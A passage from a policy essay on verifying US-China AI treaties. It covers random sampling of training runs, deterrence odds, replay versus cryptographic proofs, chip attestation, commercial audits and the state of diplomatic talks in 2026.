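Random checks can deter cheating even if they miss many violations. A prover that needs to stay undetected, which Shavit calls a "covert adversary", must weigh the risk of being caught before it cheats, and it cannot know which segments the verifier will check.

The risk accumulates if the prover has to cheat repeatedly. If a country hid one false segment in each of ten runs, and each audit had the 4.6 percent chance of detection from the earlier example, the chance of finding at least one would be

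1 − (1 − 0.046)¹⁰ ≈ 38 percent

A country that needs to cheat only once faces the original 4.6 percent chance of being caught. Sampling is therefore better at deterring a long series of violations than at deterring a single training run that might give a decisive advantage.

Deterrence also requires a penalty that the other side would impose. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the loss of shared benefits, an end to the other party's restraint and, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks. All of these would also hurt the country that imposed them, so a prover might expect its rival to hesitate, especially after a mismatch that a faulty chip could explain. To discourage a series of small, ambiguous violations, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability.

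A treaty has to deter its members from cheating and reassure them that the others are complying. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that an agreement could work without trust, but that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A 4.6 percent chance of exposure might deter a cautious government from cheating without convincing its rival that it has complied.

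Arms-control treaties have relied on random checks before. Shavit notes that under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. This precedent supports sampling in general, but it doesn't help in choosing between replay and proof to check a sampled segment.

### The objections to replay

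The most serious objection to replay is that nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier training run with a hostile government as the prover. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the approaches in their report need years of research before anyone could use them. Baker and colleagues expect provers to find ways around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues also list tests for deceptive code and data among the main unsolved problems for replay.

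Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, predicts that a deadly accident will drive Trump and Xi to negotiate directly (interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). The United States would then have to make sure that China had stopped, and he says the technology to do this confidently does not exist today. He also considers a formal treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it.

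Supporters of verification reply that some methods are available immediately, including physical inspections. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are also available and need no new hardware. A large project employs many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 529 and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Whistleblowing and interviews may become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research and developers need fewer people.

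The lack of a demonstration may also reflect how little money the field has received. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, and a programme announced in 2025 that expected to spend $2 million to $10 million on hardware mechanisms. These sums are small compared with the cost of a single frontier training run, so slow progress is weak evidence that the problems can't be solved, though more money would not guarantee a solution.

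Intrusive inspection is a separate problem. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and Baker and colleagues think that countries could similarly disclose where their AI data centres are. What happens inside the data centres is much more sensitive, because anyone who copies a final checkpoint has the model. Sampled proofs would avoid this danger more directly than isolated clusters do.

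### Domestic rules and commercial audits

The case for replay is weaker when a government regulates its own companies. A regulator can search offices, demand records and bring criminal charges, and it can usually trust some of the companies that supply the developer. Baker and colleagues point out that this trust makes verification much simpler. A verifier does not need separate sensors to estimate how much computing a chip did if it trusts the chip's counters, or have to take samples apart to check for hidden circuits if it trusts the chip's designer.

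Attestation could then be good enough. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations without exposing confidential material. An AI company might try to extract a key from its chips, but it would normally have no help from the chip maker or the state.

Commercial audits often concern even narrower claims. A customer may only want to know that a provider is using the model it advertised and not a cheaper one. Baker and colleagues explain that this requires checking the declared computation but not searching for hidden data centres. Systems such as FlashProve suit this purpose because the customer gets useful evidence even if the provider has thousands of other chips.

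These successes do not carry over directly to a treaty. A government acting as the prover may have help from the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the developer in deceiving the verifier. Some of the security researchers Baker and colleagues interviewed said their field rarely plans for so many participants acting together. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that self-reporting under national rules in the EU, the United States and China does not replace external verification.

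Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. The parties would agree on a narrow set of claims to check and withhold all other information. Narrow claims make verification less intrusive, but rivals would still need evidence that the claims left out nothing important.

### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

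The United States and China are talking about AI safety, but not yet on a scale that would require replay. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi prepared the way for a government dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal summit result, while Washington had not issued a similar statement. It predicts that concerns about access and verification will make the talks vulnerable.

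When the presidents met again in September, the most concrete result was an apparent agreement to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. They point out that leading AI companies in the two countries do not provide the information even this channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no reporting duty or deadline.

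Neither the United States nor China has an agency that is obviously ready to run a replay programme. The main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Three replays of a run like Llama 3.1, at $4.6 million each, would use nearly all of the American agency's budget. China has broader powers over its companies but divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* adds that many of China's most skilled specialists work in private institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

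In 2025, after American proposals for tracking features in chips, Chinese officials rebuked Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. After this dispute, it is hard to imagine China accepting attestation from American chips, because a feature that reports on a chip's work or location looks much like the one it objected to. Replay would not need such a feature, but it would need inspectors and foreign computers in or near Chinese data centres, which China may find no easier to accept.

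At least one Chinese expert sees promise in cryptography. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also supports tamper-evident records and repeatable tests by third parties. Dong's view is not Chinese policy, but it suggests that proofs could have a political advantage that a comparison of computing requirements would miss.

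In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US dialogue with China to develop verification measures before they are needed for an agreement. According to Delo, the next round of talks was due in November.

Better technology might not be enough to bring about an agreement. Cankaya argues in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that people see an AI arms race as inevitable partly because robust verification isn't available. But he reports no clear consensus on how much a tested, ready-to-use system would change governments' decisions. He also notes that China's leading AI companies mostly do not express serious concern about AI risks in public, and he is unsure whether this reflects their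 views or their caution.
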